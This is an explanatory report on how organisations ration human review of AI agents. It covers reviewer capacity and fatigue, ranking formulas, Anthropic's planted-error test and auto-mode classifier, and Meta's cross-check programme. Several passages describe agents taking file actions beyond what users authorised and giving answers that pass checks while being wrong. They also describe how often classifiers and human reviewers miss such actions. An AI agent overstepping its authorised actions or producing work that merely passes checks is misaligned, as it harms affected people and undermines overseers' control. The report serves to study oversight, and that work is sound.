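# Who Gets Human Review When AI Agents Act Faster Than People Can Check

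## What human review of AI agents is and why it has to be rationed

In human review of AI agents, a person examines particular decisions or actions of an agent and has the power to change them. An AI agent is software, usually built on a large language model, that pursues a goal by choosing and taking actions, such as answering a customer, refusing a refund, editing a file or closing an account. Agents act faster than people can read, so organisations that run them at scale have people review some cases and let the rest stand. Choosing which cases people see is rationing, and it determines who has a chance of getting an error in their case corrected. Organisations faced the same problem earlier with automated decisions in content moderation, insurance and welfare. Much of the evidence on the effects of rationing comes from those fields, because agents that deal directly with the public are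 recent.

### How an agent works

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent by a loop in which a language model plans how to make progress, acts through the tools it has, observes the outcome and repeats. The software around the model, called the harness, turns the model's output into actions and feeds the results back. A developer can also insert a pause for human approval in the harness.

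An agent that handles refund requests looks up the order, examines the customer's photograph of the damaged goods, finds a clause in the returns policy, decides whether the clause applies, and pays or refuses. Nobody wrote that sequence down beforehand. Foster (2026) contrasts agents with ordinary software in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*: "a process executes a program; an agent pursues a goal". An engineer can inspect a conventional program's refund rule before launch and know how it will treat later cases. There is no finished rule to inspect in an agent, because it works out what to do as it runs. Testing narrows the range of likely failures, but people discover some failures only by looking at cases.

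### Where a person can step in

When an action needs approval, the harness stops the agent at a checkpoint before it acts and waits for a person to agree. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) distinguishes checkpoints that developers attach in advance to particular actions from reviews that begin while the agent is running, for instance when the software coordinating several agents detects unusual behaviour or rising costs. Approval can prevent a loss entirely, but the agent and the customer both have to wait.

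When monitoring an agent, a person follows the log of its actions as it works and can pause, redirect or stop it. Checking afterwards means reading the result and, where necessary, the record of the steps behind it. A late check can only undo what is still reversible. For example, a deployer can pay a wrongly refused refund a week late, but it cannot take back a letter sent to a customer's employer.

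Review on request happens only if the person affected by a decision asks for it, as when a user appeals an account suspension. An appeal does not guarantee that a person will read it. According to Engadget's *Even Meta's Oversight Board thinks its rules for banning accounts are baffling*, many users had the impression that Meta's systems had decided "with no human oversight, even on appeals".

Human oversight is broader than human review. It also includes what Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, call steering, which means setting an agent's instructions, permissions and limits before it starts. Steering can reduce the number of errors, but it doesn't involve examining individual cases. A person who can only watch an agent isn't a reviewer either, because they can't intervene. Reid and colleagues list the relevant powers, including stopping an agent, revoking its access to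 tools and rolling back its actions.

### The user who supervises and the deployer who supervises

A developer who runs a coding agent on a personal project both sets the task and checks the work. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) focuses on this kind of user, who both uses and oversees the agent and may stop paying close attention after enough requests for approval. When such a user skips a check, they bear most of the resulting loss themselves.

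The situation is different when an organisation's agent acts on other people. The deployer is the organisation that puts an agent to work and decides how people supervise it. An affected person is anyone who gains or loses by the agent's action. They may be a customer or someone with no tie to the deployer, such as a person named in a document that the agent misreads. If the deployer cuts back on review, someone else may be harmed by the mistake and may never learn whether anyone checked. Reid and colleagues, who consulted marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and startups in mid-2026, found outward-facing agents mostly in narrow, high-volume roles such as processing submitted documents and resolving customer queries. The rationing problem is most severe in such work, where each decision is small and there are a great many of them.

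### What checking an agent's work involves

Most of the close observation so far concerns people who supervise agents for their own work. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 software developers in July and August 2025. The developers spent a good part of their effort before the agent started, setting limits, drafting a plan with it, and breaking the task into pieces small enough to check. They rarely watched an agent in real time. They talked most about checking its work afterwards, which was slow for two reasons. First, they had not written the code, so they had to work out its logic before they could judge it. One developer who wanted only a small change, such as to a font size, spent a good while finding out how the code worked. Second, they had to check everything again after each correction, because an agent asked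 to fix one fault might alter other parts of the code.

So the developers took shortcuts. They treated the agent's plan as a faithful account of what it had done, took passing tests as proof of correct code, skimmed, and trusted the agent on the subjects they knew least about. They also rationed their attention. One developer read and approved every line of code destined for a larger system, while another was content to let the agent "just run wild" on a prototype. Developers checked more carefully when a mistake would hurt them more, which is sensible when the person checking is also the one who would be harmed.

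Passi and Singh watched a computational biology laboratory test agents on routine research tasks. One task was to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The correct method averages each fly's speed and then averages across flies. The agent instead used a single fly to represent the whole group. That fly's speeds happened to be close to the group's average, so the answer passed the laboratory's numerical check. The researchers found the error only when they retraced the agent's steps. The lead researcher described another fault that can occur when an agent moves data between two programming languages, one of which counts from zero and the other from one. Every label shifts by one video frame, but the code runs without errors and the graph still looks plausible.

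Checking an agent's steps takes time even when the question is trivial. Passi and Singh cite a test in which five cooperating agents had to name the two US presidential birthplaces farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages and produced a 7,230-word log, so auditing their one-line answer would take about half an hour of reading. Better displays have not yet solved this problem. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) found in three user studies that participants missed small but consequential errors in a standard log of the agent's steps. A redesigned interface helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but did not meaningfully improve their accuracy.

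This evidence has limits. Twelve of the 17 developers worked for the same company as the interviewers, all were regular users of agents, and their tasks were fairly small. Samir Passi co-wrote both field studies and the paper with Mitchell, so the three are not fully independent. None of the three followed staff who check an agent's decisions about the public, and one such decision, a refund, takes less time to examine than a change to a large codebase.

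If an agent settles 10,000 cases a day and a proper review takes ten minutes, reviewing every case would take more than 200 full-time reviewers. Twenty reviewers could check fewer than one in ten. Sending more cases to the same twenty people wouldn't solve the problem, because their attention is limited too. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a system that escalates five actions a day (passes them to a human reviewer) with one that escalates five hundred. It concludes that the second is less safe, because routine cases use up attention that the dangerous one needs. This result comes from modelling, not from observing reviewers at work.

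### What a review is worth

Choosing between cases requires some way of comparing them. The usual one is an expected value:

**value of a review = chance of error × catch rate × loss avoided**

The chance of error is the probability that the agent's decision is wrong. The catch rate is the probability that a reviewer who sees a wrong decision corrects it, and the loss avoided is what the correction saves. With a 5% chance of error, a 60% catch rate and a correction that saves $1,000, a review is worth $30 (0.05 × 0.60 × $1,000).

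The formula follows from a comparison in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026). Let $q$ be the probability that a result is correct, $L$ the loss from an error, $c$ the cost of a review, and $r$ the probability that an error remains after review. Accepting the result at once costs $(1-q)L$ on average, and reviewing it costs $c + rL$. Review is therefore the cheaper course exactly when

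$$(1 - q - r)\,L > c.$$

If reviewers introduce no errors of their own, $1-q-r$ is the chance that the agent makes an error times the chance that a reviewer catches it. The left-hand side is then the value of a review, and a review is worth doing when that value exceeds its cost.

*Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) shows that when the number of reviews is capped, total cost is lowest if reviewers take the cases with the largest expected saving. They should stop when the expected saving reaches zero, even if they could review more. The proof assumes that the estimated probabilities of error are calibrated, meaning that about 10% of the cases given a 10% chance of error are wrong.

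Ranking answers by suspicion alone, without the catch rate, can fill the review queue with errors that the reviewer can't correct from the available evidence. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 720 answers to questions about financial tables and scientific claims, with errors planted in half of them and review allowed for one answer in five. One ranking used suspicion alone. The other multiplied suspicion by how readily the available evidence could correct the error and by how serious that type of error was. Both rankings gave the reviewer almost the same number of wrong answers, but the evidence could repair about 43 of those ranked by suspicion alone and about 102 of those ranked by all three factors.

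But the second ranking also left more of the serious errors unreviewed, because those were often hard to correct. In the run that Park and colleagues break down by type of error, it selected none of the answers that overstated the scope of a claim. No human reviewers took part, and a fixed rule decided what counted as repairable, so the experiment does not show how large the difference would be in an office. It does show that the formula can give a low rank to someone whose case is hard to correct, even when the mistake is grave.

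A larger question sits in the last term, because the formula does not specify whose loss counts. The financial-document paper writes only that an error "incurs loss", and Park and colleagues set seriousness by type of error. A deployer has to fill the term in, and its choice is the basis of allocation, the quantity by which it ranks cases for review. Three are in contention:

- Ranking by customer value gives priority to customers whose departure would cost the deployer the most revenue.
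- Ranking by legal exposure gives priority to cases in which an error could bring the heaviest fine, lawsuit or regulatory penalty.
- Ranking by harm at stake gives priority to cases in which an error would cost the affected person most, whether or not that person is a customer.

An invented example shows how far these can diverge. A telephone company's agent takes three actions, each with a 5% chance of being wrong and a 60% chance that a reviewer would correct the error. The table gives the loss from each action if it is wrong.

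| Agent's action | Deployer's revenue | Deployer's liability | Affected person's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses a $300 credit to a large business account | $8,000 | $300 | $300 |
| Omits a legally required notice from a contract | $100 | $10,000 | $50 |
| Cuts off a prepaid line that a courier needs for work | $120 | $200 | $2,500 |

The value of a review is 3% of whichever loss the company counts. If a review costs $10, only the business account is worth checking when the company ranks by revenue, because that review is worth $240. Ranking by liability selects only the contract ($300), and ranking by harm selects only the courier ($75). The agent, the reviewers and the error rates are the same in all three rankings. In practice the three kinds of loss overlap more than this, because when a court awards compensation, an affected person's loss becomes a liability for the company.

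### Allocation without a written rule

Some deployers write down how they rank cases for review, as Meta did in its cross-check programme, which gave posts by prominent users additional review. Without a written rule, review still goes to some people and not to others. A team that takes cases in order of arrival is also ranking them, and anyone still waiting when the shift ends gets no review.

Time-outs work in a similar way, and can undercut a ranking even where one exists. When Meta decides which user reports people should see, it considers how widely the post is spreading and how severe the suspected violation is. But a report that nobody reviews within 48 hours closes automatically, according to a case summary from CYRILLA, a database of digital-rights law. In February 2023 a user reported one Facebook post three times under the rule against violence and incitement. The reports closed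 without human review and the post stayed up. Engadget's *Meta’s Oversight Board raises concerns over automated moderation of hate speech* traces automatic closing to early 2020, when Meta wanted to free its reviewers for high-risk reports. That aim is defensible, but the time-out also means that when capacity runs out, the person who complained bears the consequences of any error.

Default settings may matter most for agents, because they determine whether a human sees an action at all. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, originally asked users to approve each action. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) found that newer users switched to full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. In August 2026 the company changed the default on several plans to an automated check that lets safe actions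 proceed and blocks risky ones, and an October update extended the check to most of its Claude apps (Anthropic, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). Users can switch back, and defaults managed by an organisation do not change, according to Anthropic's product documentation (2026). Anyone who leaves the settings alone, as one interviewed developer said he did, accepts the supplier's choice of which actions get human review.

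When human review is allocated without a plan, it may not go where an error would do the most harm. In Anthropic's usage data, people were involved in some way in 87% of agents' actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on highly complex ones. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, and that harder tasks may come from experienced users, who give agents more independence. The figures rely on an AI model's classification of individual actions, about half of them in software engineering, and complexity doesn't measure potential harm. Still, people were involved less often in the work with the most steps that could go wrong, and this could have happened without any deployer choosing it.

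## How many cases people can check, and when to hire more reviewers or slow the agents

### Measuring review capacity

Review capacity is the number of cases reviewers can check in a period while still catching errors. A deployer can get cases per reviewer and minutes per case from its own logs, but reviewers who approve everything unread raise the first figure and lower the second, which makes them look efficient. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI systems that write, defend and test software, therefore adds three indicators: the median review time compared with the time available for the decision, the length of the queue, and the override rate (the share of machine decisions that reviewers change) compared with the machine's measured error rate. According to the paper, an operator who never overrides a machine known to make errors is not reviewing its decisions, even if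 the documented process requires review.

Suppose an agent is wrong in 5% of cases. Reviewers who catch 60% of its errors will change at least 3% of its decisions. If they change only 0.5%, their catch rate can't be higher than 10%. If they change 3%, they could still be catching fewer than 60% of the errors, because some of the changes may have replaced correct decisions with wrong ones. The agent's error rate has to be measured separately, for example with a random audit.

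The deployer can measure the catch rate directly by slipping cases it knows to be wrong into the queue and counting how many the reviewers correct. If they correct 60 out of 100, the catch rate is 60%, give or take about ten percentage points. Halving that margin takes about 400 planted errors. The planted errors have to resemble the ones the agent really makes, because crude ones make the catch rate look too high. The deployer also needs to include decisions it knows to be right, because otherwise a reviewer who rejects everything would get a perfect score.

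The share of flagged errors that reviewers correct can matter as much as the quality of the system that selects cases. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates an AI system that flags suspect payments in SNAP, the US food-benefit programme, for people to correct. When reviewers corrected 60% of the real errors among the flagged cases, 17 jurisdictions reached the target through AI flags alone, compared with 21 when reviewers corrected all of them. Raising the AI's detection rate from 60% to 100% produced the same improvement.

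### What people catch when they check agents

Anthropic ran a planted-error test of manual approval before it made automated checking the default in its coding agent. It hired 1,053 professional testers and, partway through each session, replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers had little to lose because they were not working on their own code, and Anthropic was comparing manual approval with its own replacement for it. Both facts could make people look worse at this than they are, but neither readily explains the decline within a session.

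In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Most commands are safe, so the figure alone doesn't show carelessness. But the same users reject 39% of the agent's plans, which suggests that they engage more with a few large decisions than with many small ones. The wording of the prompts also matters. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had let actions through automatically. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it permits whatever the script contains.

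In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people each completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent and had time to inspect its work. In two of the six tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic checks didn't detect. Participants knew that those checks covered only basic functionality, but they fixed the defect in only 28 of the 71 tasks that had one. In 79% of the misses, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5, so asking reviewers how sure they are is a poor way to find bad reviews.

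Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes where they missed it. Some of the extra time probably went into repairs, but the gap is still a reason for caution if a deployer wants to double its capacity by halving the time per case. Seeing a recent failure also seemed to help. Participants caught 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had ended in an obvious failure, but only one of 11 when a correct task came between the failure and the hidden defect. Eleven is a small sample, but if the pattern holds, reviewers will check a more reliable agent less carefully because they go longer without seeing it fail.

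*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* reports three user studies, with 12 participants each, in which people missed small errors in an agent's work. In the first, an agent calculated how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes, and ten of the twelve completed answers were wrong. In six of them, the agent had failed to find the youth price and estimated it, and only three participants noticed. In the second study, participants recognised 39% of wrong answers when a flowchart summarised the agent's steps, and 65% when a checklist set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between designs, so the comparison is rough. People who accepted a wrong answer often said they did so because the agent's process seemed reasonable. In the third study, accuracy was 73% with the standard log and 77% with a redesigned interface built around the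 checklist. Confidence rose most among participants who had accepted a wrong answer.

Dhanorkar and colleagues point out that most experiments on oversight use artificial checking tasks and proxy measures, and that is largely true of these experiments. Trained staff who see hundreds of similar refund decisions might recognise errors that a newcomer would miss, or they might stop looking for them. A deployer can't tell which from the literature, so it has to test its own reviewers.

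### Laws that rely on human oversight

Governments relied on human reviewers well before AI agents arrived. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2022) examined 41 policy documents from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, fourteen insist on human discretion, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful". Green argues that none of the three approaches protects people reliably. A token human step exempts a decision from the first kind of rule. Discretion often makes matters worse, as when judges in several US jurisdictions detained defendants whom an algorithm had recommended releasing. None of the seven documents that require meaningful involvement defines it precisely.

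Much of Green's case is based on automation bias, people's tendency to defer to an automated system and check less themselves. It leads to errors of omission, when people fail to act because the system gave no alert, and errors of commission, when they follow its advice despite evidence against it. Police in London judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they were. In one evaluation that Green reports as an exception, child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of a screening tool's errors.

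Later evidence on judges is also mixed. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in judicial decisions, reports that some judges did better than the algorithm's recommendations, but that in sentencing, a defendant's age, marital status, employment and race predicted when judges departed from its advice. The experiments with coding agents support Green's pessimism about untested reviewers, but they don't show that review must fail. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, participants fixed 28% of hidden defects in the first round. They fixed 51% in the second, after seeing how their earlier solutions fared, though practice alone could explain part of that gain.

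Green would require a government agency to justify an algorithm in writing before using it, with evidence that any planned human oversight works, and to obtain public approval. A planted-error test is one way to get that evidence.

### When escalating more cases lets more errors through

If reviewers tire, each extra case they receive makes them less reliable on the next. *Oversight Has a Capacity* models this effect with 125 actions of coding agents, many of them chosen because they are hard to judge. The author labelled 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as actions to block. An automated guard gives each action a risk score from 0 to 100, allows those below a threshold and escalates the rest to a reviewer. The reviewer's reliability after $\ell$ reviews is

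$$r(\ell)=\max\bigl(0.2,\;1-0.02\,\max(0,\ell-C)\bigr),$$

where $C$ is the number of reviews the person can do before tiring. With $C=50$, the reviewer catches every dangerous action among the first 50 cases, 80% at the 60th and only 20% from the 90th onwards. The author then lowers the threshold step by step, which sends more cases to the reviewer, and records the share of dangerous actions that get through.

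| Reviews before tiring | Best share of actions to escalate | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through at full escalation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Safety peaks somewhere below full escalation. The guard lets dangerous actions past if it escalates too few cases, but escalating too many wears the reviewer out before the dangerous ones arrive. In the table, at a capacity of 25, moving from full escalation to the best share cuts the dangerous actions that get through from 57% to 42%. Doubling the capacity as well lowers this to 22%. Two reviewers with a capacity of 25 each who split the queue would do at least as well as one with a capacity of 50, because each one's load grows half as fast.

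The peak follows from the simulation's assumption that reliability falls with load. Results from Anthropic's testers provide some support for that decline, but the testers' reliability started at about 17%, whereas the simulated reviewer's starts at 100%. With real reviewers, more dangerous actions would probably get through at every setting. Three AI personas also stood in for human raters in a test of how far people might agree on which actions are risky. They agreed only moderately, and the pragmatic persona called 87 actions safe while the cautious one called 45 safe.

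### Putting a price on a reviewer's attention

The value of a review, as calculated for one case, leaves out the other people waiting in the queue. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, put a price on that delay. In their model, several agents share one person. Each agent lacks a piece of information, such as the longest delivery time a buyer will accept, and can either search old records for it or ask. The person is free in any period with probability $a$ and answers at most one question at a time. Each unfinished task $i$ costs $w_i$ per period. The price of sharing the person between tasks $i$ and $j$ is

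$$\Delta_{ij}=V_{ij}-V_i-V_j.$$

When tasks $i$ and $j$ share one person, their total expected cost rises by $V_{ij} - V_i - V_j$, where $V_i$ and $V_j$ are the lowest expected costs when each task has its own person and $V_{ij}$ is the lowest expected cost of the two together when they share. If neither agent can find its answer alone or do other work while it waits, this added cost is $\min(w_i,w_j)/a$, where $w_i$ is the cost of delaying task $i$ by one period and $a$ is the chance that the person is free in a given period. Suppose a manager is free half the time and delaying the two tasks costs 4 and 1 per period. The task that costs 1 goes second and waits two extra periods on average, so sharing adds 2 to the expected cost.

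Across 864 simulated groups of three or four tasks, a policy that includes these prices cost 18% to 31% less on average than three simple rules, such as always asking. Most of that saving came from planning each agent's work well. Adding the prices saved only 1.1% compared with a policy that planned this way but ignored the other agents. In larger simulations, that advantage rose to 12.1% with 48 tasks, so pricing attention matters most when many agents depend on one person.

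Wang and colleagues also prove that no method that scores each case separately will always put the right question first. In their example, task A is urgent but its agent will probably find the answer in the records, while task B is less urgent and its agent probably won't. The person should answer A first. But if there is also a task C that only the person can resolve, B should go first, because A's agent will probably find the answer and leave the person free for C. When only the person can settle any of the cases and no other work remains, ranking them by how much harm delay would cause is optimal. Many disputed refunds fit that description, so a simple ranked list may work well for them. The model assumes that the person's answers are always correct, and it covers questions an agent has identified, not errors it hasn't detected.

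### How much of the shortage the deployer chooses

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) calls people's capacity to verify machine work the binding constraint on economic growth. But a single deployer's review capacity depends partly on how much it budgets for review, and that budget depends on whose losses the deployer counts.

In the earlier example, a telephone company's agent may wrongly cut off a courier's line. That mistake would cost the company $320 in revenue and liability, so a review is worth $9.60 to it. If a review costs $10, the company won't pay for one, even though it is worth $75 to the courier. The company would leave this case unreviewed even if qualified reviewers were idle.

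The same calculation determines the size of the team. Suppose an agent settles 10,000 cases a day, and 960 of them are worth a $10 review when the deployer counts only its own losses. At ten minutes a case and eight hours a day, the deployer needs 20 reviewers. If counting affected people's losses raises the number of cases to 2,400, it needs 50. A manager with 20 busy reviewers will correctly report that capacity is scarce, but the deployer created the shortage of 30 by counting only its own losses.

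Some errors even make the deployer money. If an agent wrongly refuses a $300 refund to a customer who is unlikely to buy again, the deployer keeps the $300. If a reviewer corrects the mistake, the deployer pays both the refund and the reviewer's wages. Legal liability can reverse that incentive, but only if someone is likely to discover the error.

Reviewers can be scarce even when there is money to hire them, because training takes months, some reviews need rare expertise, and a sudden surge in cases can overwhelm a team that is normally large enough. A deployer that blames a shortage of reviewers should be able to say which of these causes applies and what another reviewer would cost.

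### Hiring, slowing down or narrowing the task

Hiring more reviewers raises capacity without limiting the agent, but the gain depends on whom the deployer hires. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, beginners fixed 17% of hidden defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, though the study had only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. If those rates applied to cases with a 5% error rate and a $10 review, each corrected error would cost about $1,200 with beginners and $350 with advanced programmers. A deployer could therefore pay skilled reviewers far more per case and still spend less per corrected error. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends reviewers who can do the task unaided and who practise it regularly, and Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating reviewers to protect their attention.

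Slowing the agents works sooner than hiring reviewers. If 20 reviewers can check 960 cases a day and an agent escalates one case in five, the agent can handle 4,800 cases a day without the queue growing. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the term "fictional human oversight" for arrangements that look like human control but have little practical force. Its remedies include minimum review budgets for safety-critical decisions and fixed failure thresholds for halting or reversing a deployment. A deployer could apply the same idea to review by pausing new cases when the queue passes a set length or the share of planted errors that reviewers catch falls below a set level.

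Slowing the agents makes everyone wait, including people whose cases would have been handled correctly. According to MIT Sloan's account of his work, Catalini also expects that limits restricting AI to assisting human workers won't hold under competitive pressure, and he recommends building verification into the way organisations use these systems. Competitive pressure is a strong objection to one company slowing down alone, but a weaker one to a rule that also binds its competitors, or to a delay that covers only actions the deployer can't reverse. Holding an account closure for a day, for example, slows an agent's work only a little.

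Narrowing means taking certain actions away from the agent or attaching conditions to them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes how OpenAI did this with Operator, an agent that uses websites. Operator asks for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences, requires active supervision on sensitive sites such as email, and declines some high-risk tasks. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a similar approach, in which Claude Code may read files and edit those inside its project without a check, because such edits are easy to review and undo. An automated classifier examines riskier actions, and after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the system refers the matter to a person.

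A classifier doesn't catch everything, however. Anthropic's missed 17% of a small set of real actions that had gone beyond what users authorised. Removing a permission is more secure. A refund agent that can pay claims of up to $100 but can't refuse any will never wrongly refuse one. But staff have to decide the claims it can't pay from the beginning, so narrowing an agent's permissions can increase the need for staff. Removing permissions makes most sense for rare actions that do grave harm. For a steady flow of ordinary decisions, the deployer has to hire more reviewers, slow the agents down or accept the errors.

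### When more review isn't worth having

Customers also bear at least part of the cost of review, through higher prices or slower service. In the example with 10,000 cases, the extra 1,440 reviews would cost $14,400 a day, or $1.44 a case. So even a deployer that counts everyone's losses should stop adding reviews when the next one would cost more than it saves. It should also compare review with improving the agent. At a 5% error rate and a 60% catch rate, those 1,440 reviews would correct about 43 errors a day. Lowering the agent's error rate from 5% to 4% would prevent 100 a day, including errors in cases that no one reviews, although the errors that reviewers correct may be more serious.

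Review can also make decisions worse. Let $p$ be the agent's error rate, $k$ the catch rate and $f$ the share of correct decisions that reviewers wrongly overturn. Review then increases the number of errors when

$$(1-p)\,f > p\,k.$$

Suppose an agent makes 100 errors in 10,000 cases, and its reviewers catch 60% of them but also overturn 1% of its correct decisions. They fix 60 errors and add 99. If the agent made 500 errors, the same reviewers would fix 300 and add 95. So as an agent improves, reviewers who are no less accurate than before can start to add more errors than they fix. Review may still be worthwhile if the errors it fixes are much more serious than those it adds.

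In a 2019 study by Green and Chen, described in *Man and machine*, people who saw an algorithm's recommendations predicted more accurately than those who didn't, but less accurately than the algorithm alone. When a dispute has a verifiable answer, *Oversight Has a Capacity* suggests measuring how accurate the person and the machine each are, then using the more accurate one. This comparison can't settle disputes where reasonable people disagree about the right decision.

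A person who reviews what an automated check lets through may also catch a smaller share of errors than their overall catch rate suggests. In Anthropic's planted-error test, the classifier missed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands. The human testers stopped only six of those 116, or about 5%, compared with 13.6% of all 1,053. Deployers who add reviewers behind an automated check therefore need to test them on the errors that check misses. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

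## Ranking by customer value

Companies that give their most valuable customers priority for human review rarely publish how they do it. The fullest public record comes from content moderation at Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, which started the programme it now calls cross-check in 2013. In September 2021 the Wall Street Journal reported on internal documents about the programme from Frances Haugen, a former employee. Meta then asked for advice from the Oversight Board, a body of outside experts that reviews its moderation decisions. Meta fully answered 58 of the Board's 74 questions, and the Board published its findings in *Policy advisory opinion on Meta's cross-check program* (2022).

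### Two queues for a second look

Meta told the Board that it tried to enforce its rules about 100 million times a day, for example by removing a post or covering it with a warning screen. Even at 99% accuracy, that would mean a million mistakes a day. Cross-check addresses only one kind of mistake, a penalty for a post that broke no rule. Meta holds back the penalty and leaves the post up while a person reviews it again.

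The first queue is for accounts on lists that Meta keeps. When software or a moderator flags a post from a listed account, a regional team reviews it. If that team also thinks the post breaks the rules, it passes the case to the Early Response Team, which can apply exceptions that ordinary moderators can't, such as an allowance for newsworthy posts. The Early Response Team may consult lawyers, communications staff and, rarely, the company's leaders. A post can go through five reviews, counting the one that flagged it, and the process ends as soon as any reviewer decides it is acceptable.

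This stopping rule favours the person who posted. Extra reviews save more harmless posts from removal, but they also leave up more posts that break the rules. Suppose reviewers make mistakes independently, and each wrongly clears a rule-breaking post 10% of the time. After two extra reviews, 19% of flagged posts that break the rules will stay up, and after four, 34% will. If each reviewer also wrongly confirms a violation in a harmless post 30% of the time, a flagged harmless post has a 9% chance of removal after two extra reviews and under 1% after four.

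The second queue, which Meta opened to all users in early 2022, ranks flagged posts by algorithm instead of using a list. The algorithm scores each post by the sensitivity of the topic and of the account, the severity of the penalty, the chance of a mistake and the number of people the post is likely to reach. The same regional teams review the highest-scoring posts, but only if they have time after reviewing posts from the listed accounts. Contractors sometimes review some of the rest. If nobody reviews a post within two to four days, it "times out" and Meta applies the original penalty.

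The algorithm seems to have been good at finding mistakes. In February 2022, reviewers decided that about 80% of the posts they examined from the second queue broke no rule, and between March and May the figure was about 70%. The Board concluded that Meta was very probably penalising a significant number of harmless posts when they timed out. The Board gives no error rate for the posts that nobody reviewed, which may have had lower scores and fewer errors.

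For listed accounts, the share of flagged posts that reviewers cleared ranged from 30% to 90% over the year. When the share was near 30%, a hundred reviews spared about 30 posts a penalty, while a hundred reviews in the second queue spared 70 or 80. The comparison is rough because a listed account's case could take several reviewers. Meta gave the Board no evidence that it tracked whether the final decisions were correct, so some of the cleared posts may have broken the rules.

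Only about 0.01% of flagged content reached reviewers who could apply every exception. Meta guaranteed that posts from listed accounts would reach those reviewers before any penalty, but most posts in the second queue never did. If a listed newspaper and an unlisted blogger posted the same photograph, the newspaper might keep it under an exception that no one reviewing the blogger's post could grant.

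### Who got onto the lists

In October 2021 the lists held about 660,000 users and other entities, such as pages, according to Meta's *Reviewing high-impact content accurately via our cross-check system*. They fell into six categories:

- governments and civic figures
- people and organisations involved in major world events
- media organisations, businesses and creators, including advertisers
- accounts that Meta had often penalised by mistake
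- accounts where a mistake could create legal risk
- accounts whose content Meta was already examining

For businesses, media and creators, one criterion for listing was a set amount of spending on Meta's apps or revenue from them. Meta says it lists "advertisers of high value" partly to protect revenue. It also considered the seniority of the executives who would have to sort out a mistake, and tagged an account "extremely high severity" if a mistake might reach the chief executive or chief operating officer. The Oversight Board took this to mean that a key purpose was to avoid provoking people who could contact senior executives or stir up a public controversy.

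When Meta explained the programme, it emphasised journalists in conflict zones and community leaders who draw attention to hate speech. But it told the Board it had no comprehensive system for choosing which journalists or human rights defenders to list. By contrast, a dedicated team made sure all eligible government officials were enrolled.

The lists also favoured rich markets. The United States and Canada had 9% of Facebook's monthly users, 20% of the listed accounts and 42% of the content that went through the first queue. Average revenue per person there was about 12 times as high as in Asia-Pacific. These figures don't prove that Meta picked accounts by country, since companies and celebrities with worldwide audiences may be concentrated in North America. A spending threshold would still tilt the lists towards rich markets. The lists also affected the second queue, because account sensitivity,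 which Meta took largely from them, was one of its two most heavily weighted factors.

### The people a protected post can hurt

Meta listed more accounts than its reviewers could handle. Final decisions on those accounts' posts took more than five days on average, but averaged about 12 days for posts from the United States and about 17 for those from Afghanistan and Syria. One post waited 222 days. According to Meta, the posts that waited longest were ones it had rated less severe.

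One case doesn't fit that account. The Board cites press reports that the footballer Neymar posted intimate images of someone without their consent. The video was viewed 56 million times on Facebook and Instagram over more than a day before Meta removed it. Meta attributed the delay to a backlog. It left the account open, although the normal penalty was to disable it. Meta later announced a deal with Neymar to stream games on Facebook. The Board noted the deal but didn't show that it had influenced the penalty.

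The person in the video was affected, but the ranking did not account for their interests. Meta told the Board that it generally considered preventing mistaken removals more important than limiting views of rule-breaking posts, because of "the perception of censorship". A deployer that chooses cases by customer value tends to look for errors that hurt the customer, and nobody looks for errors that favour the customer but can hurt someone else.

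### What Meta changed

The Board made 32 non-binding recommendations. Meta labelled 11 as fully accepted and 15 as partly accepted, said it was assessing one, and declined five. The table tracks seven of the 32.

| Board's recommendation | Meta's first reply | Later position |
|---|---|---|
| Don't run cross-check with a backlog | Accepted | Meta reported clearing the backlog for listed accounts in 2023 |
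| Separate business accounts from those listed on human rights grounds | Accepted in part | Assessing feasibility, March 2026 |
| Publish clear criteria for listing | Accepted in part | Still refining them, March 2026 |
| Recheck every listed account at least once a year | Accepted in part | An automated process has replaced the yearly check for some accounts |
| Publish error rates and waiting times | Accepted in part | Still validating the figures, March 2026 |
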